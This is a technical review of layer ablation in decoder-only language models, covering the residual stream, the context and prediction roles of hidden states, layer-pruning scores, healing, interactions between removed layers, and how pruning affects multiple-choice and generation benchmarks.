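# Layer ablation in language models: which layers are needed to represent the context and which to predict the next token

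## The two jobs of a layer

Layer ablation is an experiment in which a researcher removes one or more layers from a trained neural network, runs what remains, and measures how much worse the output gets. Researchers use it on language models to find out which layers a model needs and what it needs them for. The common kind of language model, the decoder-only transformer, predicts each word in a text from the words before it. Each of its layers has two jobs at every point in the text, and removing the layer stops both. The layer prepares information that later points will use, and it helps predict the next word.

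### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The word "tokens" can be a single token or, in an example from *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025), the three pieces "to", "k" and "ens". At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives a five-token prompt whose right continuation is "Berlin". A good model gives "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much lower one, and "Paris" a much lower one still.

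Each token starts as a vector, its embedding, and each layer in turn adds to that vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total, the embedding plus everything added so far, the residual stream. What a layer adds stays in the stream for all the layers above unless one of them cancels it. Every position has its own stream, which is 4,096 numbers wide in the 32-layer model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026).

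A layer consists of two sublayers, attention and a small feed-forward network (MLP). Write $h_i^l$ for the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, so that $h_i^0$ is the embedding. In the Llama and Qwen models that Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, took apart, layer $l$ computes

$$a_i^l = \mathrm{Attn}^l\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h^{l-1})\big)_i, \qquad \hat h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l,$$

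$$m_i^l = \mathrm{MLP}^l\big(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_i^l)\big), \qquad h_i^l = \hat h_i^l + m_i^l.$$

The first line adds the attention output to the stream, and the second adds the MLP output. Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. It comes before each sublayer, which is why this design is called pre-normalisation.

The MLP acts on each position alone, so attention is the only place where anything passes from one position to another. Patel, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *TokenGate*, give the usual form. Each position's normalised state yields a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, through three weight matrices:

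$$q_i = W_Q\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_i^{l-1}), \quad k_j = W_K\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_j^{l-1}), \quad v_j = W_V\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_j^{l-1}).$$

$$a_i^l = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j' \le i}\exp(q_i^\top k_{j'}/\sqrt{d})}.$$

Here $d$ is the length of a query, and $W_O$ maps the result back to the width of the stream. The match between query $i$ and key $j$ sets the weight $\alpha_{ij}$, and the weights decide how much of each value ends up at position $i$. The condition $j \le i$ makes attention causal: a position draws on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones. (A real layer runs several such heads side by side and adds up their results. Most models also rotate the queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so that word order counts.)

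After the top layer $L$, one more matrix turns the state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_i^L)\,W_{\mathrm{out}}\big).$$

The cross-entropy loss, $\ell_i = -\ln p(x_{i+1} \mid x_{\le i})$, measures how well the model predicts the next token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token $x_{i+1}$ that came next, and its unit is the nat. The loss is 0.69 nats for a token with probability 0.5 and 2.30 nats for one with probability 0.1.

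Small differences in average loss matter a lot. In *Almost Free State Prediction Separation*, Langford, Godey and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary model of about a billion parameters to a final loss of 2.8957 nats per token, or a typical probability of about one in eighteen for the right token. From runs of 100 and 150 billion tokens, they calculated that doubling the training would lower the model's loss by about 0.037 nats. An ablation that raised that model's loss by 0.04 nats would therefore undo the gain from roughly one doubling.

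### One state, two uses

The state $h_i^{l-1}$ has two roles in these equations. At position $i$, layer $l$ adds its output to the state, and later layers add theirs, until the final sum gives the next-token prediction $p_i$. At every later position, the state enters layer $l$ only through $k_i$ and $v_i$, because a layer's keys and values are the only parts that give it access to earlier tokens, as Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) point out in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two roles for every hidden state.

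In the prompt "The capital of Germany is", with one token per word, "Germany" is at position 4. In layer 1 of a four-layer model, its key and value come from the bare embedding, so they contain little more than the word's identity. Attention compares its query with the keys of "The", "capital", "of" and "Germany". The layer adds the attention output and then the MLP output to the state, which can now also contain information about capitals. Layers 2 and 3 repeat these steps. In layer 4, the key and value come from $h_4^3$, which is the embedding plus the six outputs added by layers 1 to 3. Layer 4 then adds its own two outputs, and the output matrix turns $h_4^4$ into probabilities for the word after "Germany", although the prompt already contains that word, "is".

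| Layer | State of "Germany" behind its key and value | Where the layer's additions at "Germany" can still reach "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $h_4^0$ (embedding only) | keys and values in layers 2, 3 and 4 |
| 2 | $h_4^1$ | keys and values in layers 3 and 4 |
| 3 | $h_4^2$ | key and value in layer 4 |
| 4 | $h_4^3$ | nowhere |

The next token, "is", draws on "Germany" in each of the four layers, and its own top state $h_5^4$ has to produce "Berlin". Computing $h_5^4$ doesn't require $h_4^4$, the top state at "Germany". Deleting both of layer 4's additions at "Germany" while keeping that layer's key and value would therefore leave the probability of "Berlin" exactly the same. This follows from the equations for any model of this type, so no experiment is needed. *UniPrefill* (2026) also relies on the fact that the prediction after a prompt depends only on the last token's top state. Deletions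 in lower layers can affect the prediction. For example, deleting layer 3's additions at "Germany" changes the key and value in layer 4, which may change the answer.

*RidgeFill* (Johnston and Smith, 2026) uses this difference to process long prompts faster. For most prompt tokens, the model's upper layers compute only the keys and values and skip everything else, including the MLP. In the top layer, this does not change the model's output. In the other upper layers, the skipped additions would have fed the layers above, so the method has to estimate each layer's input from a lower layer's state, and the estimate has errors.

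Some recent models depart from the plain equations, so an argument about "the top layer" has to be checked against the model's architecture. In Qwen3.8-27B, 48 of the 64 layers keep no keys and values. Instead, they fold each token into a running state that later tokens use. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the upper layers take their keys and values from a projection of a middle layer's state, so what an upper layer adds at a token does not affect what later tokens get from that token.

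The two uses can require different information. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) gives two sentences that both end in "done", one about a merger and one about an operation. The hidden states just before that word should give much the same prediction, but any text that follows depends on whether the subject is a company or a patient. The paper also found that the final hidden states align with the next token, while the attention values better capture the meaning of the sentence.

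Training pushes on both uses at once. Monea and colleagues split the gradient, the signal that tells the training procedure how to change the weights $\theta$, by where it comes from. With $\theta_i$ for the weights as position $i$ uses them, and a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\Big[\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i + \sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j\Big].$$

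The first term improves the prediction at position $i$. The second improves the predictions at later positions and flows back to position $i$ only through the keys and values.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, trained models without the second term. In the simplest version of an artificial task that rewards preparing a number early, the loss rose from 0.0074 to 1.26, which is no better than always answering zero. On ordinary text, removing the term made little difference to a small GPT-2-type model. Features useful for predicting the next token were mostly useful for later tokens too. The gap between models trained with and without the term grew with model size, and at 2.8 billion parameters it was no longer negligible.

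By 2026 two groups had instead given each job its own stream of states. Monea and colleagues added a second step after each token to make the prediction, and the model soon discards that step's keys and values. At 1.7 billion parameters, the loss fell from 2.458 to 2.390 nats. A control model with the same extra step but both jobs in one stream reached 2.410, so the separation itself accounts for about 0.02 nats of the improvement. In Langford and colleagues' model, the prediction stream writes no keys or values at all, and the loss was 0.028 nats lower than the ordinary model's after the same number of training tokens. With equal compute, their full version did slightly worse than the ordinary model, and only the versions that switched on the separation late in training did better. The two jobs therefore seem to interfere with each other slightly, but neither experiment locates them in particular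 layers of an ordinary model.

### Prefill, decode and the cache

A language model answers a prompt in two phases. Prefill runs all the prompt's tokens through the layers in parallel and stores every layer's keys and values in a cache. Decode then generates the answer one token at a time. Each step attends to the cache and adds the new token's keys and values to it, so the model doesn't have to recompute the whole text for each token.

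Caches are large and take time to fill. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) puts the cache of a typical 70-billion-parameter model at about 320 KiB per token, or 40 GiB for a 128K-token prompt. Johnston and Smith report that filling the cache for 120,000 tokens took 128 seconds on Qwen3.8-27B with one A100 processor.

During prefill, the model does not need to predict the word after "Germany". It must still compute that token's keys and values in all layers, as *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) notes, because later tokens attend to them. During decode, after the model produces "Berlin", that word becomes the input at position 6, and a single pass through the four layers both writes its keys and values and predicts the next word. *POP* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dual role of decode and describes prefill as only encoding the context.

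The last prompt token, here "is", falls on both sides of the contrast because it belongs to the prompt and also predicts the first word of the answer. *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) follows the common convention and counts that first prediction as part of prefill. He and colleagues instead process the token as the first decode step. "We skipped these layers during prefill" therefore describes a different experiment under each convention, and the difference can decide the result if the score depends on a one-word answer.

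Measuring loss on a stored text makes the phases even less distinct. The model processes the whole text in one parallel pass and gets a score at every position, so each token is used both as context for all later tokens and to predict the next one. Prefill and decode are phases of use, and they match the two jobs only roughly.

### What a removal measures

An ablation removes or replaces part of a model's computation to see what changes in the output. The part can be very small. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes removing a single direction $\hat w$ from a state, $h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w)\hat w$, and measuring the fall in accuracy. For a whole layer, He and colleagues write the removal as an identity mapping, $h_i^l := h_i^{l-1}$, so both of the layer's additions are dropped and the state passes to the next layer unchanged. If the layer is removed at only some positions, the experimenter must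 also decide what the other positions attend to in place of the missing keys and values.

An ablation tests whether a model's behaviour depends on a layer, which is different from whether the layer contains some information. Researchers usually test for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover a property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from the model's internal states. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) warns that the information a probe can recover need not drive the model's behaviour. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that ablating the features in Llama-3.2-1B that fed only the probe changed none of the model's top predictions. Ablating the features that fed only the output changed all of them but barely changed the probe's score. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found something similar in a different kind of network, which solves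 puzzles by repeated passes. Probes could recover many facts about a Sudoku or a maze, but removing those facts had about as much effect as random controls. "This layer represents the context" can therefore mean that the information is there or that later predictions get worse without it, and an ablation tests only the second claim.

If layer 3 is removed from the four-layer model at every position, as is usual, the probability of "Berlin" might fall from 0.5 to 0.1, which raises the loss by 1.61 nats. "Germany" and the other earlier tokens lack layer 3's additions, so "is" attends to altered keys and values in layer 4. But "is" also lacks layer 3's additions to its own state, from which the model predicts the next token. The increase in loss could come entirely from the damaged context, entirely from the damaged prediction, or from both, and the two effects may not be additive. Measuring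 the loss more precisely would not separate them. To do that, the experimenter has to alter the earlier positions and leave the predicting one intact, as Ben-Artzy and Schwartz did when they altered the states of previous tokens, or do the reverse.

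## Choosing a block of layers and removing it from the whole model

The simplest layer ablation skips a block, which is a contiguous run of layers, at every token position. To skip the $n$ layers from $s$ to $s+n-1$, the experimenter passes the state that enters layer $s$ unchanged to layer $s+n$:

$$h_i^{s+n-1} := h_i^{s-1} \quad \text{for every position } i.$$

In the four-layer model with the prompt "The capital of Germany is", skipping layers 2 and 3 leaves an ordinary two-layer transformer in which the state after layer 1 goes straight into layer 4. Layer 4 then computes its queries, keys and values from $h_i^1$ instead of $h_i^3$, both at "Germany" and at "is". Each layer attends only to its own keys and values, and the skipped layers don't run at any position, so no keys or values are missing.

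Skipping layers in code usually means deleting entries from a list of layers. Models with more than one kind of layer need extra care. While working on *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found that some Gemma layers had the wrong type of attention after a removal. All their published numbers come from runs after the fix.

A model with $L$ layers has $L-n+1$ blocks of $n$ adjacent layers, so a 32-layer model has 25 blocks of 8 layers. Counting every length from 1 to 32, it has $32 \times 33/2 = 528$ blocks, few enough to test every one. If the layers don't have to be adjacent, there are 10,518,300 ways to remove 8 layers out of 32, too many to test in practice.

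### Scores for choosing a block

The most direct way to choose an 8-layer block is to run all 25 shortened models on the same text and take the one with the lowest added loss, which requires a full pass over the text for each candidate. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B piece by piece, measuring all the remaining candidates again after each removal, in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026). This took 4.6 hours on average on one GPU, compared with less than nine minutes for a score computed only from the intact model's states.

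The direct method takes much less compute on a small text. Su and colleagues evaluated 319 shortened versions of Llama-3.1-8B in 384 seconds by using only 16 passages of 256 tokens. The choice was slightly noisy, since the best set of layers on those passages was also the best on 16 others in 13 of 17 settings. With 64 passages, both groups of passages always gave the same choice on the two models they checked.

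Cheaper scores compare the state that enters a block with the state that leaves it. If the two are almost the same, the reasoning goes, the block does little and can go. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used the angular distance

$$d(s,n) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_T^{s-1}\cdot h_T^{s+n-1}}{\lVert h_T^{s-1}\rVert\,\lVert h_T^{s+n-1}\rVert}\right),$$

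where $T$ is the last token of a text. The distance is 0 for two states that point in the same direction and 0.5 for two at right angles. Gromov and colleagues averaged it over 10,000 texts and removed the block with the smallest value. They used the last token because, under causal attention, only its state depends on the whole text. One pass of the intact model over each text gives the distances for all 528 blocks.

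*ShortGPT* (2024) introduced a similar score called block influence. Despite the name, it applies to a single layer. In the form that *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) gives, with this report's indices, it is

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{X,i}\left[\frac{h_i^{l-1}\cdot h_i^{l}}{\lVert h_i^{l-1}\rVert\,\lVert h_i^{l}\rVert}\right],$$

an average over texts $X$ and all token positions $i$. The fraction is the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output, so a score near zero marks a layer as removable. The sign varies between papers: in *Prune&Comp* (2025), a high block influence means high similarity, and the layers with the highest scores are the removable ones. That paper also lists Taylor scores, which estimate how much a removal would change the training loss. One version of them always keeps the first four and last two layers, because removing those does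 severe damage.

Neither the angular distance nor block influence measures how removing layers changes the model's output. Suppose a state has two components, $(100, 1)$, and the output depends only on the sign of the second. A layer that changes the state to $(100, -1)$ reverses the output but has a block influence of only 0.0002, while a layer that changes it to $(-100, 1)$ doesn't affect the output but has a block influence of almost 2, the maximum. The angular distance also covers only the last position, although skipping the block at earlier positions changes what the last token attends to.

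Hinostroza and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any set of distinct labelled texts and any small number $\epsilon$, they showed how to construct a transformer that labels every text correctly and has one layer whose cosine score is $\epsilon$, the lowest in the model. Removing that layer makes every answer wrong. The layer makes a tiny change that later layers amplify, while the other layers make large changes in components that do not affect the answer.

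A milder form of this occurs in real models. Layer 16 of OLMo, an open language model, has a very low cosine score, but removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average over ten datasets. Hinostroza and colleagues then compared the cosine score with the change in accuracy for 28 middle layers in each of three models. The correlation was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, where a perfect linear relation would give −1. The cosine score put a layer at the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, only slightly better than the 96.4% expected from a random order. The errors were substantial in 53.6% of cases.

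Measuring the output directly avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the text or task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematical instructions and by about 1% on a set of programming instructions.

Su and colleagues found an even larger conflict between measures when they removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. They tested the shortened models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. When they chose layers by loss on Wikipedia text, they removed middle layers, and the models scored 27.0% and 24.7%. When they chose by block influence, they removed deeper layers, and the models scored 67.1% and 68.4%, although the loss on Wikipedia text was considerably higher. (All these models included a linear correction for the missing layers, explained below in the comparison of contiguous and separate removals.)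 A sweep therefore finds the layers that matter least for one measure, so the experimenter has to choose that measure before choosing which block to remove.

### How many deep layers can go

In 2024, *ShortGPT* reported that a model could keep about 90% of its performance after losing about 25% of its parameters through layer removal. Gromov and colleagues removed much more, testing increasingly long blocks in seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. For each block length, they removed the block with the smallest angular distance. These blocks were mostly in the deeper part of the model, just before the end. Blocks that included the last layer had nearly the largest distances, so the method almost never chose them.

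Accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat as the removed block grew, then dropped sharply to the level of guessing. The drop came after 45% to 55% of the layers were removed in the Llama-2 models, about 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, followed a similar pattern.

Gromov and colleagues also briefly trained the shortened models, which they called healing. They trained small add-on matrices with QLoRA on 164 or 328 million tokens of ordinary web text. Healing changed the MMLU results only modestly, so that accuracy dropped when slightly longer blocks were removed, but it had a much larger effect on next-token loss. The loss of unhealed models rose to the level of random guessing at about the same point where MMLU accuracy collapsed, while the loss of healed models rose slowly and steadily. Llama-2-70B fell to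 the level of guessing on MMLU once 40% to 50% of its layers were removed, but its healed loss kept rising gently up to the removal of at least 80%.

Healing also made the choice of block less important. Gromov and colleagues tried simply removing the deepest layers except the last one, without measuring any distances. Accuracy fell quickly before healing, even for short blocks, but after healing this method did almost as well as choosing the block by angular distance. They conclude that healing repairs the mismatch where the two remaining parts of the model meet and does not teach the model new knowledge.

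Hinostroza and colleagues later found that after removing 25% of Llama-3-8B and healing it, a random selection of layers was competitive with selection by accuracy or cosine. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, selection by accuracy scored 60.5 and selection by cosine 59.6. At 50% removal the methods differed clearly again, with 42.2 for accuracy, 31.2 for cosine and 20.5 for random selection. (The researchers picked the best training epoch on the test set, which inflates the scores of all the methods.) The score after healing shows what the remaining layers can learn to do with a little training, so an experimenter who wants to know which layers the original model uses should measure the pruned model before healing.

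When Gromov and colleagues removed layers from Llama-2-70B, accuracy fell from the start, with no flat region, on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a text, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require a written solution. They suggested that shallow layers store knowledge and deeper layers do more complex work such as reasoning.

The choice of layers accounts for part of that difference. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B but chose the layers by accuracy on each task's training set. HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75% after they removed 22% of the layers, and GSM8K accuracy barely fell after the first two removals. Besides using a different score, their method removes layers one at a time from anywhere in the model, whereas Gromov and colleagues' method removes a contiguous block. When they compared their method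 with the original contiguous-block procedure, some of the differences were smaller, but they drew the same conclusion. If accuracy on a reasoning task falls as soon as deep layers are removed, that is therefore weak evidence that reasoning needs every layer.

### Deleting and swapping single layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested each layer separately in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted one layer at a time from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. They also swapped neighbouring layers, so that layer $l+1$ ran before layer $l$. A swap removes no computation, but it gives both layers inputs they never received in training. On a million tokens of text, they measured how much the predicted probabilities changed and how often the model's most likely next token stayed the same.

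Lad and colleagues report that the models kept 72% to 95% of their original next-token accuracy after layers were deleted or swapped, without fine-tuning. In every model, however, deleting the first layer spread the predictions over many tokens and made them useless. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Middle layers tolerated both deletion and swapping, and swapping did less harm. They based a hypothesis of four processing stages on this pattern.

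Swapping middle layers does less harm than deleting them. This suggests that a layer's exact position matters less than having its computation somewhere nearby. It also suggests that unfamiliar inputs alone do not explain the damage from deletion, because swapping creates them too.

Lad and colleagues deleted each layer at every position, so a large change in the predictions does not show whether the layer was needed to represent the context or to predict the next token. The last layer is an exception because what it adds at earlier tokens never reaches the prediction, so deleting it can only disrupt the predicting step. If deleting a layer barely changes the predictions, neither the context nor the prediction depended much on that layer, unless two effects happened to cancel out.

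### One block or separate layers

A researcher might expect to find a good 8-layer block by adding up the results for single layers. This works only if the losses add up, and for neighbouring layers they do not. Write $c(S)$ for the added loss after removing a set of layers $S$. The interaction between two removals $i$ and $j$ is

$$\mu(\{i,j\}) = c(\{i,j\}) - c(\{i\}) - c(\{j\}).$$

It is zero if the two losses simply add up and positive if removing both costs more than the sum.

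Su and colleagues measured this in four autoregressive language models. They grouped the layers in pairs so that they could test removing every combination of up to six pairs (four in the largest model), which produced about 53,000 shortened models. Each original model had three to five critical pairs, usually the first ones. Removing any one of them more than doubled the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss), adding more than 0.69 nats to the loss. None of the best combinations removed any of these pairs.

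Among the other groups, the interaction was positive for neighbours and shrank with distance, falling close to zero beyond about ten layers. A contiguous block contains the most pairs of close neighbours, so these interactions add the most to the damage from removing it. The table gives the perplexity Su and colleagues measured for the best contiguous block, relative to the best combination of any kind.

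| Model | 6 layers removed | 8 layers | 10 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | equal | 28% higher | 77% higher | 588% higher |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64% higher | 252% higher | 512% higher | 447% higher |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% higher | 34% higher | 76% higher | 190% higher |
| Qwen3-14B | equal | 18% higher | not tested | not tested |

When 8 or more layers were removed, the differences ranged from 0.17 to 1.93 nats per token, and the best combination in every model consisted of two or three separate runs of layers.

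Su and colleagues tested several explanations for the interaction. It remained when they replaced each removed layer's output with its average, which gave the later layers more familiar inputs, so it comes from the lost computation. Neighbouring layers may compute similar things and partly compensate for each other, which would explain why removing both does so much damage. The evidence for this was clear in two of the four models, weak in the third and absent in the fourth.

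*The Structural Scalpel* (2025) had argued the opposite: removing scattered layers severely disrupts the flow of information through the model, so one should remove consecutive layers. Su and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on what happens after the removal. In a second set of tests, they added a linear repair from an earlier method called ReplaceMe. Just before the gap, the last remaining layer multiplies its MLP output by a matrix $T$, which the researchers fit so that

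$$\hat h_i^{s-1} + m_i^{s-1}\,T \;\approx\; h_i^{s+n-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the state the missing block would have produced. One matrix covers the whole block, so it also makes up for much of the interaction among the missing layers. With this repair, the best contiguous block was the best combination of layers to remove in 9 of 18 settings and within 5% of the best in 13. Su and colleagues removed 12 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 13.7 when intact. The best combination had a perplexity of 84.2 without repair, and the best with repair had 35.1.

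The repair is useful for making a model smaller, but it changes what the ablation tests. A low loss after the repair shows that a linear map can replace most of what the block did, though the model may still need that computation.

The same tests gave another measure of how much a score loses by leaving out the output. Let $\delta_t$ be the error that remains at token $t$ after the repair, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of the total loss with respect to the state at that token. Su and colleagues scored each block by

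$$\sum_t (g_t \cdot \delta_t)^2,$$

which is large only if the error points in a direction that affects the loss. Like the cosine score, it requires no shortened models, only a forward and a backward pass of the intact one. The block with the lowest score was within 5% of the best possible block at 19 of 22 block lengths. The block with the smallest cosine distance was that close at only 2 of them.

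In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) removed layers from LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which refines a whole sequence over repeated denoising steps instead of writing from left to right. They chose the layers with the highest cosine similarity between input and output, and tested this both with and without a rule against removing consecutive layers. The table shows how much of its original accuracy LLaDA kept on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

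| Layers removed from LLaDA-8B | GSM8K, no neighbours | GSM8K, neighbours allowed | HumanEval, no neighbours | HumanEval, neighbours allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 32 | 94% | 95% | 83% | 70% |
| 8 of 32 | 94% | 40% | 60% | 8% |

On GSM8K, the rule made no difference when 6 layers were removed but a very large difference when 8 were. Whether the removed layers are neighbours may not fully explain this, because the rule also changes which layers are removed. Spacing alone was not enough, since removing 8 evenly spaced layers left 71% on GSM8K.

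Goel and colleagues did not run this comparison on an autoregressive model. They tested Qwen2.5-7B only with the rule against neighbours, and it did much worse than LLaDA. It kept 82% of its GSM8K accuracy without 2 of its 28 layers, 42% without 4 and 6% without 6. The fall from 94% to 40% is therefore evidence only about LLaDA. Su and colleagues' exhaustive tests are better evidence about autoregressive models, and separate runs also did better in those tests when there was no repair.

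Goel and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-7B's collapse to autoregressive training, which they think leaves less redundancy between layers than diffusion training does. Their choice of layers and tasks may also explain it. They chose the layers by cosine similarity, which was a poor guide in the autoregressive models of the other two 2026 studies. Choosing them by loss or accuracy might have preserved more of the model's performance. All their tasks also require the model to write out an answer, and removing layers damages this ability more easily than it lowers multiple-choice scores.

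### Training a model to skip its middle layers

If the middle layers of a trained model are partly redundant, a new model might learn to skip them when a token is easy. Lawson and Aitchison (2025), in *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers*, built such a model. In the first half of the layers, a small gate at each layer $l$ adds a number to a running total for each token:

$$S_i^l = \sum_{l' \le l} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w^{l'}\cdot h_i^{l'} + b^{l'}\big), \qquad g_i^l = 1 - \min(S_i^l, 1).$$

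ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the total never falls. The model multiplies each layer's additions at that token by $g_i^l$, and each layer in the second half uses the gate of its mirror image in the first. Once the total reaches 1, the token skips a span of layers centred on the middle of the model, and the span is wider the earlier this happens.

Lawson and Aitchison trained 12-layer models of this kind on about 10 billion tokens and compared them with ordinary models of 2 to 12 layers. Without a penalty in the training loss, the gates stayed open and the models performed much like the ordinary ones. With the penalty, tokens did skip layers, but the loss was no better than that of an ordinary model with fewer layers and the same estimated compute. That estimate assumed the best case, in which skipping a layer saves all of its compute.

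The models were about the size of the smallest GPT-2, so the result does not rule out a benefit in larger models. The design also prevents later tokens from attending to a token in any layer it skips, so the model cannot save computation on predicting what follows a token without also removing that token from the context in that layer.

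## Why answer-choice scores can survive when generation fails

Gromov and colleagues could remove up to about 40% of Llama-2-70B's layers with little effect on MMLU, but the model's accuracy on GSM8K started falling with the first removal. The two benchmarks differ in subject and scoring, and the difference in scoring accounts for part of the gap.

### Two ways to score an answer

On a multiple-choice benchmark, the experimenter usually ranks the given answers by likelihood. The model receives the question $x$, and the experimenter reads off how probable it makes each option $o$. For an option of $|o|$ tokens, a common score is the average log-probability

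$$s(o) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \ln p(o_t \mid x, o_{<t}).$$

The model doesn't generate any text when it is tested on MMLU or HellaSwag in this way. Its answer counts as correct if the right option has the highest score. On MMLU the options are typically the letters A to D, so the result depends only on four probabilities at the last prompt token. On HellaSwag the options are whole endings of a passage, and the experimenter feeds each one into the model token by token.

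On GSM8K and HumanEval, the model writes its own answer. He, Fu and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most likely token. A rule extracts the final number from each GSM8K solution for checking, and a test suite runs the HumanEval code. A single wrong digit or missing bracket can make the whole answer wrong.

### Scores after removing a quarter of the model

He, Fu and colleagues shortened or narrowed three models by 25% as baselines for their own method. ShortGPT removes the layers with the lowest block influence. SliceGPT keeps all the layers but removes rows and columns from their weight matrices. Both change the model at every position in the prompt and the answer. The last column shows HotpotQA, which requires a written answer that combines facts from several documents in the prompt.

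| Model | Version | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K | HumanEval | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | intact | 68.33 | 79.50 | 79.68 | 68.29 | 55.66 |
| | ShortGPT | 65.80 | 61.93 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 3.81 |
| | SliceGPT | 34.97 | 51.19 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 8.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | intact | 74.95 | 76.60 | 81.50 | 92.07 | 65.49 |
| | ShortGPT | 33.85 | 48.24 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 16.37 |
| | SliceGPT | 39.16 | 44.50 | 13.95 | 17.68 | 38.33 |
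| Gemma-3-12B | intact | 71.46 | 81.96 | 73.62 | 82.32 | 59.62 |
| | ShortGPT | 23.81 | 30.32 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| | SliceGPT | 22.95 | 34.12 | 1.67 | 0.00 | 4.18 |

Llama-3.1-8B lost 2.5 points on MMLU and almost its entire score on GSM8K and HumanEval after a quarter of its layers were removed. The other two models lost most or all of their MMLU ability as well. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU and roughly 0% on GSM8K, so Gemma's scores of 23.81% and 0.91% show no measurable ability on either benchmark. Removing layers can therefore leave likelihood scores largely intact, but it often lowers them sharply too.

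The gap also depends on whether the experimenter removes MLP or attention sublayers. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, removed individual sublayers from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which scores 62.1 on MMLU and 48.4 on GSM8K when intact. Removing eight MLP sublayers lowered these scores to 59.1 and 0.0, while removing eight attention sublayers lowered them to 62.0 and 36.2.

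### Ranking needs only the order of a few options

Suppose the intact model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.5 after "The capital of Germany is", and a shortened model gives 0.02 to "Berlin", 0.005 to "Bonn", 0.003 to "Paris" and 0.3 to "the". The shortened model is still right if the experimenter ranks only the three cities, but when it generates an answer, it starts with "the". Its loss on "Berlin" is also 3.2 nats higher than the intact model's.

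Let $z_i$ be the score of token $i$ before the softmax, and let $\Delta z_i$ be the change that the removal causes. "Bonn" overtakes "Berlin" only if

$$\Delta z_{\text{Bonn}} - \Delta z_{\text{Berlin}} > z_{\text{Berlin}} - z_{\text{Bonn}}.$$

An error that lowers all the cities equally leaves their order unchanged, however large it is. The full distribution is less forgiving. For small changes, He, Sun and colleagues derive

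$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{i\sim p}(\Delta z_i),$$

where $p$ is the intact model's distribution and $q$ the shortened model's. The left side is the average added loss on tokens drawn from the intact model's own predictions. It grows when the errors differ between likely tokens, for example when "the" gains and "Berlin" loses.

In a test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with eight attention sublayers removed, the letters A to D were mostly not among the most likely next tokens on simple multiple-choice prompts, such as which planet is known as the Red Planet. The removal changed the probabilities of the top tokens a lot, but the four letters tended to stay in the same order. The small number of options helps explain why the ranking survives in this model.

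He, Sun and colleagues also found that removing layers barely changed the direction of the hidden states and of the scores $z$, but changed the probabilities considerably. They conclude that the softmax amplifies the damage. Part of this difference comes from their use of cosine similarity, which counts every token in the vocabulary equally when applied to the scores, but depends almost entirely on the few most likely tokens when applied to the probabilities.

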